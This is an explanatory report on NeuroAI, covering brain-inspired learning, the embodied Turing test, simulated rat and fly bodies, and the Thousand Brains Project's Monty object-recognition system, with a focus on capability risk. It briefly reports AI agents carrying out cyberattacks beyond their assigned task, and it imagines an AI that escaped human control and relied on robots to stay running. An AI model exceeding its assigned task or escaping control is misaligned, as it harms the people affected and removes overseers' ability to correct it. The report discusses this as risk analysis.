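# NeuroAI research programs and which brain discoveries could most accelerate general AI

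## What NeuroAI is and why a brain discovery could be a risk

NeuroAI combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers study brains to find principles for building better AI, and they use AI to model brains. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a US National Science Foundation workshop, includes both kinds of work in its definition. An earlier paper also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for AI that draws on neuroscience. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes brain-like computer chips and living nerve tissue. The dispute over risk is about work that uses ideas from brains to build AI, because it could change how fast AI improves.

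NeuroAI's declared aim is to accelerate progress in AI. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) called for investment in the field for this purpose. Their premise was that a better understanding of neural computation will reveal basic ingredients of intelligence, and they expected this to lead eventually to artificial agents with human-level capabilities. The 27 authors included staff of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are well placed to use the field's findings.

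General AI (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, including long projects without human help, which are the hardest part. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, gives the example of writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars of yearly revenue, all without human intervention. He judged that the language models of the time fell far short of this, even though they did well on hard exam questions.

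### What there is to learn from a brain

A neuroscientist may discover what a trained brain contains, how it learns, or what counts as a reward for it. Songbirds illustrate all three. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times. The content is the wiring that lets the adult bird sing, learning is how each attempt changes that wiring, and the reward is the signal that marks one attempt as better than another. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this signal in dopamine neurons, whose firing tracks whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song stays as it is.

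These findings differ in their use to an engineer. Knowing which neurons store an adult bird's song doesn't explain how to build a machine that learns songs, but an engineer who knew the learning procedure might apply it to speech, chess or chemistry. Knowledge of the reward bears on what the learner ends up trying to do. Byrnes imagines a future program whose programmers can choose any reward function, the part that scores outcomes as good or bad. He thinks nobody yet knows which reward function would make the system care whether people live or die. If he is right, a team that worked out how the brain learns, but nothing about its rewards, would gain a powerful system and no guidance about its motives.

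Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's content is innate and how much is learned. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns from scratch, starting with nothing useful in it. He says most evolutionary psychologists disagree, because they believe that evolution equips the cortex with specialised modules. Zador and colleagues also stress inheritance. They argue that the genome lays down a pattern of connections that gives the newborn brain a useful starting point, and that this pattern evolved through countless trials. If they are right, a learning procedure copied from the brain would achieve less in a machine than in an animal, because the machine would lack the inherited start.

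Six parts of the brain come up again and again in this research.

- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, gathers regularities slowly from many experiences and supports perception, language and planning.
- The hippocampus stores single episodes after one or a few exposures.
- The striatum belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that pick one action from the candidates the cortex supplies; dopamine adjusts the choice according to past reward, as LibreTexts' *Motor Control Parietal and Motor Cortex Interacting with Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum* explains.
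- The cerebellum calibrates movement, for instance by retuning the reflex that steadies the gaze when a person puts on new glasses.
- The hypothalamus generates drives such as hunger and, in mice at least, the urge to seek company after isolation.
- The brainstem runs inborn reflexes and reacts to sudden motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Byrnes groups the first four into a "learning subsystem" and the last two into a "steering subsystem" that supplies the drives and rewards.

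### How developers train today's models

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training usually begins with random weights. The developers' software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating those shifts, sends exact error signals backwards through the layers. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next.

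The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

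Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's outputs. The reward can be based on human raters' preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing time for those steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to computing power applied when the model is used. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

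Developers already have a learning procedure that works very well, and they can set its rewards however they like. It is not yet known whether brains have a better procedure, or what it would be better at.

### The gaps that NeuroAI researchers see

The clearest gap is in physical action. Zador and colleagues point out that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. A robot has to act in real time on noisy, partial information and handle objects it has never encountered, and it cannot put things back as they were after a mistake. Language models learn from data that people collected, so a model learns the word "heavy" from the words around it, while a child has spent months lifting things before hearing the word.

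A second weakness is learning after deployment. A physician improves with every patient, but most AI systems stop learning when training ends, and their weights stay fixed in use. Developers partly compensate by letting a model look up documents, lengthening the text it can process at once, and retraining it periodically on new material. Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds because looking up a document doesn't change the model's long-term knowledge, and retraining can damage what it learned before. Their goal is continual learning, which means learning new things during use without that damage. For general AI, this gap probably matters more than dishwashing, since whoever runs a project that lasts years has to learn along the way.

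The remaining complaint is that AI needs far more data and energy than a brain. A child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while a language model needs something like the whole internet. Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" for how well a system performs after a given amount of training experience. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, the electricity for one training run would power a brain for roughly 285,000 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because developers can copy a finished model as often as they like and because evolution did part of the brain's training in advance.

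It is unclear how much these gaps will limit AI progress. In 2023 Zador and colleagues already listed the same three weaknesses, and added that language models struggled with basic causal reasoning and physical common sense. By 2026 Zador and colleagues described leading models as impressively robust within language. Meanwhile the energy used for a training run had risen about fiftyfold, from the thousand megawatt-hours that the 2023 paper gave for GPT-3, an early large language model. Inefficiency has made progress expensive but hasn't stopped it. In the 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues maintain that scaling alone, that is, making present systems bigger, is unlikely to close the gaps, though they grant that it may well keep producing gains. They would also benefit from the funding they call for. Many AI researchers, as Asterisk acknowledges, think that a large enough language model may not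 need continual learning at all.

### Why faster AI may be a harm

A finding's acceleration is how much sooner general AI arrives because people made the finding and used it. Its capability risk is the harm to expect from it making AI more powerful before people know how to make AI safe. The worry about NeuroAI is that findings with a large acceleration also carry a large capability risk.

The argument concerns how quickly work that makes AI more capable advances compared with work that makes it safe. Safety work includes alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that capability work has pulled too far ahead. He lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic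 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and AI agents from OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. In November 2026 he also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

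Amodei was writing about AI companies, but his reasoning also applies to neuroscientists. If gaining a year or two would help that much, a discovery that took away a year or two could do comparable damage. This depends on his condition that the time would be used for safety work, since losing time that nobody would have used that way is no great loss.

Byrnes also worries about what kind of AI will arrive, not only when. Today's language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, and he thinks this is why they more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing reward, and he expects the methods that make language models behave well to fail on it. Amodei values extra time partly because researchers are learning so much from current models about how AI goes wrong. A brain discovery that moved the industry to a different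 design could make some of those lessons obsolete just when researchers needed them.

### Why many researchers want it anyway

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he believes that delay would mean more deaths. He also argues that not building AI might leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In 2023, Zador and colleagues expected AI to bring economic growth and end the most dangerous and menial jobs.

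Efficiency is also politically attractive, because the expense of training concentrates AI in a few private organisations. A system that learned from less data and used less power would let universities and smaller firms build their own, but it would also let people with bad intentions do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly observes that cheap ways of copying a strong model's abilities into a weaker one help powerful AI spread.

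Some researchers expect brain-like systems to be easier to align. Asterisk argues that evolution has already built a system that trains a flexible learner to care about others, at least some of the time, and that neuroscientists could study how it works. Zador and colleagues want robots whose lower layers obey fixed safety limits, as spinal reflexes do, while higher layers learn freely. They also want systems that can detect gaps in their knowledge.

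Byrnes is also interested in how brains produce kindness, but he doubts that being brain-like is enough to make a system safe. He questions the common hope that people could inspect a brain-like system's knowledge more easily than a language model's, because a person might manage to understand one entry in the system's picture of the world and still face millions more. He adds that the system would keep changing as it learned, and that a company that paused it for inspection would fall behind a rival that did not. Zador and colleagues concede that systems that keep learning pose new problems for certification and regulation.

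### Judging a particular discovery

Much of the disagreement is about AI in general, but a neuroscientist deciding what to study or publish needs a way to judge particular findings. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it makes little sense to treat disaster as having a fixed probability. The risk from brain research also varies, since one finding may be nearly harmless and another may not be. Three questions help to tell them apart.

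A discovery about "how the brain learns" could be a rule for changing connections, a map of a circuit or a list of the things an animal finds rewarding, and each would give AI developers something different.

The risk from a brain discovery depends partly on whether anyone could build it into an AI system. Zador and colleagues say that biological insights can go unused for years because the people able to implement them do not understand their significance. Some findings are also a poor fit for current hardware. The chips that train today's models excel at dense calculations in lockstep, whereas only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. A wiring diagram alone does not produce behaviour; someone must also add the physiology.

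How much a brain discovery accelerates AI depends on how soon AI developers would have found the same method without it. Industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and its engineers may find by trial and error what a neuroscientist finds by experiment. If they would have found a method six months later, the discovery brings it forward by only six months, however important the method is. But nearly all of the money goes into one family of designs, so industry could be slow to find other ideas. Even past cases are hard to judge. Zador and colleagues trace the attention mechanism in today's language models to a principle of the cortex, while according to an article in Asterisk, the design built around that mechanism owes little to the brain.

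## The embodied Turing test and animal movement

In 2023 Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test as a goal for NeuroAI that targets AI's weakness in physical action. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart. In the embodied version, researchers build an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world, and it passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues judged that no AI system was close to passing.

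"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes a new test partly because language models had made so much progress on the original Turing test. The paper argues that this success partly reflects how readily people attribute intelligence to anything that talks to them. A conversation also doesn't test the perception and movement skills that humans share with other animals.

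An artificial animal would need to move with purpose, handle objects and cope with situations it had never met. AI systems of the time often failed in unfamiliar situations. A program that beat people at the video game Breakout could fail badly after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels. It had learned which action to take in response to which pixels, but not that the game contained objects. A self-driving car might similarly treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid no matter what, because it had no concept of a plastic bag.

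### Why they start with animals

Zador and colleagues rely on Moravec's paradox, an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988. He pointed out that chess and calculus are easy for computers, while walking, catching a ball and recognising a face are extremely hard, and that the opposite is true for people. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perfecting movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that depends on the older skills.

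Zador and colleagues conclude from this that matching the perception and movement of animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. If they are right, a neuroscientist who worked out how a mouse controls its body would have done much of the work of building general AI, and the finding could pose a large capability risk.

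There are also practical reasons to base the embodied Turing test on animals. Neuroscientists already have a lot of data on the behaviour and brains of rats, mice and monkeys. Animals evolve new physical skills quickly when their surroundings change, which suggests that these skills share a common basis. A system that faithfully reproduced the behaviour of one species might therefore need only modest changes to reproduce that of another, possibly even humans.

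The tests would become harder with each species, from worms to flies, fish, rodents and primates. The basic tests would cover moving towards food and away from threats, which nearly all animals do. More demanding tests would add combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place, weighing a reward against a danger, and handling objects precisely. Researchers would compare each artificial animal with recordings of the real one. Zador and colleagues wanted standard tasks and competitions so that different groups could measure their progress on the same scale.

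They asked for money to train researchers in both neuroscience and engineering, to build a shared computing platform comparable to a particle accelerator or a large telescope, and to support basic research on how the brain works as a whole. The platform would be expensive because training one network to control one body could take days on specialised hardware. Training researchers might matter more for the pace of AI. Decades passed between David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex and the widespread use of the image-recognition networks they inspired. Zador and colleagues suspect that the separation of the two fields helps to explain the delay. Researchers trained in both would shorten such delays for later discoveries, including dangerous ones.

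Zador and colleagues defend studying animals against engineers' frequent objection that nobody builds better planes by studying birds. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that the comparison fails because airlines don't need bird-level flight. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to watch how birds do it. This is a good argument for studying animals to build robots, but it is weaker for general AI because much intellectual work, like airline travel, doesn't require animal-like abilities.

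### From a test to a roadmap

About seventy researchers and programme managers attended the National Science Foundation's NeuroAI workshop in August 2025. In the resulting paper, Fellous, Zador and colleagues attribute AI's weakness at physical tasks to two principles that engineers neglect.

One approach is to design the body and its controller together. Brains evolved together with the bodies they control, and a well-designed body makes the brain's job easier. An owl's hearing is calibrated to the shape of its head. Tendons store and release energy during a stride, which leaves less for the nervous system to do. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect texture, pressure and slip. Most robots are rigid and have more motors than they need, because rigid bodies are easier to describe mathematically. Separate teams usually design a robot's body and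 its control system.

The other principle is prediction through interaction. According to one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, given what the body is doing, and learns from its mistakes. Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence from neurons is still disputed, but they draw a training plan from infant development. An AI system would first watch the world, then learn to predict the effects of its own actions, and finally run experiments to find out what causes what. AI developers are already working on this. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 2023 proposal, has designed a system that learns by predicting future states in an abstract form rather than predicting every pixel. Proving the theory right would therefore mostly encourage engineers to continue.

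In the first five years of the twenty-year roadmap, researchers would build simulated animals with realistic bodies and robots that keep adjusting to new terrain and loads. They would also give robots a counterpart to pain, with sensors for force, pressure and temperature that trigger a withdrawal reflex. In years five to ten, robots would learn to predict the results of their actions, share experience across a fleet and run on a common layered operating system. In years ten to twenty, they would work alongside people in ordinary homes and streets, learn continuously, and have human-level touch and smell. Fellous and colleagues warn that five-year forecasts in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic and longer ones too cautious.

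### A virtual rat

Two research groups have made some progress towards artificial animals. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind built a simulated rat with the bone lengths and mass distribution of a real one. Its skeleton has 74 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the controller can apply a turning force at 38 points. The simulation runs in MuJoCo, a program that calculates gravity, friction and collisions.

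The group used six cameras to film seven rats moving freely around an arena one metre across, with Cheerios hung on strings to encourage them to move. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body over 607 hours of recordings, while electrodes recorded neurons in either the motor cortex, which helps control movement, or part of the striatum.

The group picked about 840 five-second clips from the films to cover the rats' range of behaviour, then trained neural networks to make the simulated body copy them. Fifty times a second, a network received the simulated body's current state and the positions the real rat took over the next fraction of a second. It had to compute the joint forces that would move the body into those positions, a calculation engineers call inverse dynamics. The training software rewarded the network for matching the real rat's movements, and the network improved by trial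 and error.

The virtual rat also copied movements that were not in its training clips, well enough for the group to run it on all 607 hours. Networks with a built-in memory of recent moments did best, especially on slow movements. Small errors added up, so the simulated body drifted away from the real rat's position, and the software reset it when it drifted too far.

The group then compared the network's internal activity with the activity of the rats' neurons. In both brain areas, the network's activity predicted the neurons' firing better than any measured feature of the movement, such as joint angles or forces. Networks that copied the rats more accurately also had internal activity more like the rats' neural activity. Networks trained instead to predict the result of an action or to forecast the next movement matched the neurons less well. Aldarondo and colleagues conclude that the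 results are consistent with both areas taking part in inverse dynamics. The same neural activity could still serve another purpose, such as learning.

The group also varied the body's mass from half to twice its normal value. Networks controlling the altered bodies often copied the movements less accurately, and many predicted neural activity less well. This fits the principle that brain and body belong together, although the experiment used only one kind of simulated body.

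A year later, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a bug in their analysis software had dropped spikes from some neurons, which led them to wrongly exclude many good recordings. Fixing the bug raised the count from 1,249 to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The results stayed the same, with effects of similar size, which makes the comparison with real rats somewhat more convincing.

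### A simulated fruit fly

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) did similar work on the fruit fly, which weighs about a milligram, in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took a female fly apart, photographed the pieces under a microscope and reassembled them in software as 67 body parts with 102 degrees of freedom. They also added a simplified calculation of the air forces on the wings and simulated the sticky feet that let real flies walk on ceilings.

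The simulated fly has one network for flying and another for walking. A steering command specifies where the body should go next, and the network computes how to move the wings or legs. The flight network was trained on 216 recorded flights, about 43 seconds in total, from a larger species of fruit fly. It started with a wing beat taken from a hovering fly and learned only to adjust it, since real flies also steer by making small changes to a standard beat. This made training much faster, but flight still took about 100 million simulated steps, and walking took about a billion.

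On 56 flights not used in training, the simulated fly typically stayed within a quarter of a millimetre of the real fly's path and within five degrees of its orientation. Like real flies, it turned by making slightly different strokes with its left and right wings. But it changed its wingbeat rate by at most about 10 beats per second, whereas real flies vary theirs by up to 40.

For walking, the group trained the network on about 13,000 clips and tested it on another 3,200. The typical error in orientation was four degrees. The paper gives the typical error in position as 0.4 centimetres, which is longer than the fly and probably a misprint. The simulated fly kept about four legs on the ground at a slow walk and about three at a fast one, closely matching real flies. Oddly, it adjusted the stride of its front legs more when turning left than when turning right.

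Vaxenburg and colleagues then gave the fly low-resolution eyes. They left the flight network unchanged and trained a second network to send it steering commands based on visual input. The fly learned to hold its height above bumpy ground and to follow a winding trench without hitting the walls. This goes beyond copying, because the fly had no recording of which path to take. However, its only goal was still the one the researchers had set.

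A judge in an embodied Turing test could easily tell either simulated animal from a real one. The virtual rat moves only when it is given a recording to follow. The virtual fly cannot land and walk away, because one network controls flight with the legs folded and another controls walking with the wings folded. Neither model has muscles. But both copy animal movements well, which is part of the test.

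Both projects used networks and trial-and-error training from existing AI research to learn about animals. They took the bodies, the recordings and, in the fly's case, the basic wing beat from biology. Neuroscientists gained a new way to test ideas about the brain. AI developers gained free software and a few useful design hints, but no new learning procedure.

### Robots and the limits of scaling

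In a draft dated 1 October 2026, Fellous and colleagues argue that scaling alone is unlikely to close the physical gap. They note that the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and often needs rescuing, and that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The vacuum cleaner is weak evidence, because what people buy depends on price and reliability as well as on what laboratories can build. The omelette is a better example, because a company could disprove the claim by building a robot that can make one under those conditions.

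The successes they list complicate the claim. Legged robots that learned to walk now cope with natural terrain, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning race drones at the level of human champions. These controllers learned their skills, as the virtual rat and fly did, and nobody had to understand how the brain works first. Unlike cooking, walking and racing have a simple measure of success, such as staying upright or finishing first. Making an omelette also requires handling soft and fragile things. Learned control has therefore done much better at moving a body around than at handling unfamiliar objects.

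The most direct test of scaling is the vision-language-action model, which extends a language model to take in camera images and send commands to a robot. In the longer report from the same workshop, Fellous and colleagues doubt that these models will solve robotics, because language models work in turns while a robot must act continuously. The models are also expensive to train, tied to particular hardware and too unpredictable to be safe around people.

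These faults are real, but more data from robots might still reduce them. Engineers might also solve the timing problem by having a slower model direct a fast controller, much as Vaxenburg and colleagues had a navigator direct a flight network. It is unclear whether this would count as scaling "alone", which makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any successful robot will include some new engineering as well as a bigger model.

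Most of what neuroscience has contributed to today's robots is decades old. Reinforcement learning grew out of research on how animals learn from reward, and image-recognition networks grew out of research on the visual cortex. Fellous and colleagues say mainstream robots, including those that look like animals or people, run on hardware and software that is far from biology. If so, recent discoveries about movement have probably contributed little to recent robots. New discoveries could still help with touch and handling objects, where engineers struggle most.

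### Does intelligence need a body?

Better control of movement would matter far more for general AI if intelligence depended on having a body. Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that every agent people agree to call intelligent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. In their view, language models may already show simulated general intelligence, and adding a body may turn it into actual general intelligence.

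The argument from known examples is weak because every agent that people agree to call intelligent also eats and breathes, yet people don't conclude that AI must do the same.

Byrnes replies that people with lifelong paralysis think and write well. They have never learned about the world by picking things up or walking around, but they can still do the kind of intellectual work that defines general AI. This is strong evidence that a person doesn't need to practise moving to become intelligent.

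Defenders of embodiment have two possible answers. The first is that a paralysed person inherits a brain that evolved to control a moving body, so earlier generations did the practice. An AI system has no such ancestors. It has a very large amount of text by people who had bodies, but it is unclear how much of their experience the text passes on. Fellous and colleagues accept that language models seem to have some internal picture of the world, but note that researchers disagree about this.

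The second answer is that paralysed people do interact with the world. They see and hear, and other people respond to them. Fellous and colleagues' definition of embodiment allows for this, since it includes even simulated systems that sense their surroundings, act on them and receive feedback. But an AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message nearly meets that definition too. It lacks only the physical constraints that they say embodied systems generally have. The hypothesis is therefore either narrow enough for Byrnes's example to count against it or broad enough for general AI to satisfy it without a robot.

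AI progress since 2023 also counts against the plan of matching animal abilities first. Zador and colleagues expected human-level thought to be a fairly small step once machines could perceive and move like animals. According to Fellous and colleagues, by 2026 language models were writing working code and solving open problems in mathematics, while robots still could not make an omelette. This gap fits Moravec's paradox, but if machines can do advanced mathematics before they can match a mouse, matching a mouse is not necessary for that kind of thought. It may still be necessary for something that language models lack.

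### Better robots and general AI

General AI doesn't need a body's motor skills. The system that Byrnes describes, which could found a company, would qualify even if it could never pick up a plate. A discovery about how animals control their limbs would mainly help to build robots, such as one that could clear any dinner table, which would be a great commercial success but not general AI.

Research on animal movement could help general AI indirectly. Zador and colleagues speculate that the circuits for simple movements could provide a better basis for planning. They also note that animals turn slow, deliberate movements into fast, automatic ones, and a similar process might help a software agent that repeatedly solves the same kind of problem. These ideas are plausible, but no result from the virtual rat or the fly provides evidence for or against them. Robots could also speed up AI research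 by doing physical work in laboratories, chip factories and data centres. That would matter most if physical work, rather than ideas or computing time, were limiting the research.

For these reasons, motor control carries a low capability risk as far as the arrival of general AI is concerned. But the skill that lets a drone win a race could also guide a weapon, and capable robots would make a general AI more dangerous once it existed. A system that escaped human control today would need people to repair its computers and keep the power on, and it would need them less if robots could do those jobs.

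The withdrawal reflexes and fixed safety limits the workshop proposed would prevent many accidents, but they would do little to stop a robot from causing harm through individually safe movements, such as unlocking a door for a burglar.

One long-term goal on the roadmap concerns robots' motives. Fellous and colleagues think that robots may need internal goals, like a toddler's search for food and comfort, to explore and learn without exhaustive training data. They hope that such robots will also learn to recognise when an action is harmful or wrong. A discovery that gave machines effective drives of their own would be much riskier than one about limb movement, because it would affect what a machine tries to do. It would also be as useful to an AI system without a body as to a robot.

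## The Thousand Brains Project and the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit research group in California, is trying to work out how the cortex learns about the world and build software that learns in the same way. This would matter more for general AI than matching animal movement, because a machine could move as well as any animal and still be no good at intellectual work. The project is based on cortical uniformity, the idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one circuit, which all run the same procedure on different inputs. If the idea is right, researchers don't have to decipher the brain's machinery for vision, speech and mathematics separately. Once they understood one copy, they could build thousands and train them.

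### From a cat's cortex to a software project

In the mid-1950s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle recorded single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons stacked vertically responded to similar stimuli. He called such a group a cortical column and connected it with the vertical bands of cells that anatomists could see under a microscope (Haueis and Margulies, 2026, *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*). Hubel and Wiesel then used the concept in their Nobel Prize-winning research on vision. According to *The life of the cortical column*, physiologists later found columns in so many areas that they came to regard the column as the elementary unit of the whole cortex. In Mountcastle's view, every column performs the same computation, and an area of cortex processes sight or sound depending on which sense provides its input.

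Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta to build a research programme on this idea. He made a fortune from designing the Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer, according to *The Humanist*. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he devotes a chapter to Mountcastle and argues that the circuits look much alike across the cortex. He also argues that the human cortex grew within a few million years, which is probably too fast for evolution to have invented many new mechanisms but long enough to copy an old one. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other work. People can also write computer programs, which no ancestor needed to do. These arguments make uniformity plausible but don't prove it, because circuits that look alike may compute different things. Hawkins also grants that some regions contain a type of cell that others lack.

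Numenta's early theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, was about how the cortex learns sequences, such as the notes of a tune. It relied on an idea about dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. A spike of activity in one dendrite often doesn't make the neuron fire. Hawkins's insight, quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on Hawkins' "A Thousand Brains"* (2024), was that these spikes are predictions. They prime the neuron for an input that usually comes next, so that it fires sooner if the input arrives.

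In their Thousand Brains Theory, published in 2019, Hawkins and his colleagues also proposed that each column tracks where on an object its input comes from, using neurons similar to the grid cells that track an animal's position in a room. A column that receives input from one fingertip could then learn the shape of a whole cup as the finger moves over it. Thousands of columns would each have their own model of the cup, which explains the theory's name.

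*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a plan to turn the theory into software that could eventually have all the abilities of the human neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. In January 2025 Numenta announced that the project had become an independent non-profit, with seven full-time employees under its director, Viviane Clay. Hawkins became an adviser and board member.

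### How Monty tells a mug from a bowl

The project's software is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and reports the first measurements of its abilities.

Monty's simulated camera covers only a small patch of an object's surface at a time, like a person looking through a straw. Software called a sensor module reduces the patch to a short message giving the location and colour of the point at its centre, and which way the surface faces and curves there.

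A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, receives the message. For each object it has learned, it stores a set of points in a three-dimensional coordinate system, which the theory calls a reference frame. Each point records a location and what the sensor detected there. During training, the researchers supply the object's name and rotation while the sensor moves over its surface. The module adds each movement to the sensor's previous location to get the new one, and stores the new observation there. This learning takes only one exposure and doesn't use backpropagation. Leadholm and colleagues compare it with Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

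To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, its rotation and the sensor's location on it, and has a score for the evidence so far. Suppose Monty has been trained on a red mug and a red bowl, and a sensor that moves like a fingertip lands on one of them. The sensor detects a red, curved, upright patch. This could be the side of the mug or the upper part of the bowl, so hypotheses about both start with similar scores. For each stored point, the module calculates how the object would have to be turned for that point to match the patch. This allows it to recognise an object at an angle that was not included in its training.

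The sensor then slides five centimetres down. The module updates the location in every hypothesis:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + R^{-1}v$$

Here $v$ is the sensor's movement, $R$ is the supposed rotation of the object, and $R^{-1}$ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. If the object is the mug, the sensor should still be on an upright wall. If it is the bowl, the wall should have curved inwards by now. When the sensor detects an upright wall, the mug's score rises and the bowl's falls. A list of features alone would not separate the two, since both have red curved surfaces, but the module also stores how the features are arranged.

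A hypothesis's score drops for a mismatch in shape but not in colour. Leadholm and colleagues chose this because shape is usually a better guide to what an object is. For example, a heart symbol is still a heart if it is blue.

Some pairs are harder to separate. A mug and a soup can feel the same until the sensor reaches the handle. The module therefore lines up its models of the two leading candidates and looks for the most informative place to go:

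$$i^* = \arg\max_i \min_j \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert$$

It measures the distance from each point $x_i$ on the leading candidate to the nearest point $y_j$ on its rival, and picks the point where that distance is largest. If the mug is leading, this point is on the handle, and the sensor jumps to where the handle should be. Leadholm and colleagues call this the hypothesis-testing policy. At other times the fingertip sensor follows edges and ridges such as a rim, the way people do when they identify something by touch.

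When there are several sensors, their modules also exchange hypotheses, which the project calls voting. If one hypothesis places the left finger on a mug's rim, and the right finger is eight centimetres away, that hypothesis predicts where on the mug the right finger should be. The left finger's module sends this prediction to the right finger's module, which raises the scores of any hypotheses that agree with it. Hypotheses that both identify the object as a mug but place it in different locations don't raise each other's scores.

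The process ends when one hypothesis leads by a set margin. If none does within 500 steps, Monty outputs the most likely one. If several rotations remain equally good, as with a plain cup with no handle, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical.

### The 2025 results

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects, one at a time, in a simulator. They trained it on views of each object from 14 angles, matching the six faces and eight corners of a cube. They then made the test progressively harder. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

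| Test | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar angles with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles with sensor noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles with noise, every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The test with blue objects is the most impressive. Monty had seen these objects only in their original colours, and many of them are hard even for people to tell apart without colour. Image-recognition networks often fail when an object's surface changes, because they tend to rely on texture more than shape.

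The hypothesis-testing policy helped only slightly, because following edges already worked so well. It raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. With voting, recognition became faster as the researchers added modules, and accuracy stayed about the same. However, a trial ended as soon as any two modules were confident, and in a larger group, two are more likely to become confident early by chance. Some of the speedup may therefore not come from voting.

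The researchers also trained vision transformers, a common kind of image-recognition network, on the same objects. They stopped Monty from moving around each object so that it got no more visual input than the networks did. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a network trained from scratch with 75 passes through its training images. With only one pass, as Monty had, that network did barely better than chance. After eight views of each object, or about 600 examples, Monty reached 88%, but its average error in rotation was still 46 degrees.

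A network already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but it did much worse at judging their rotation.

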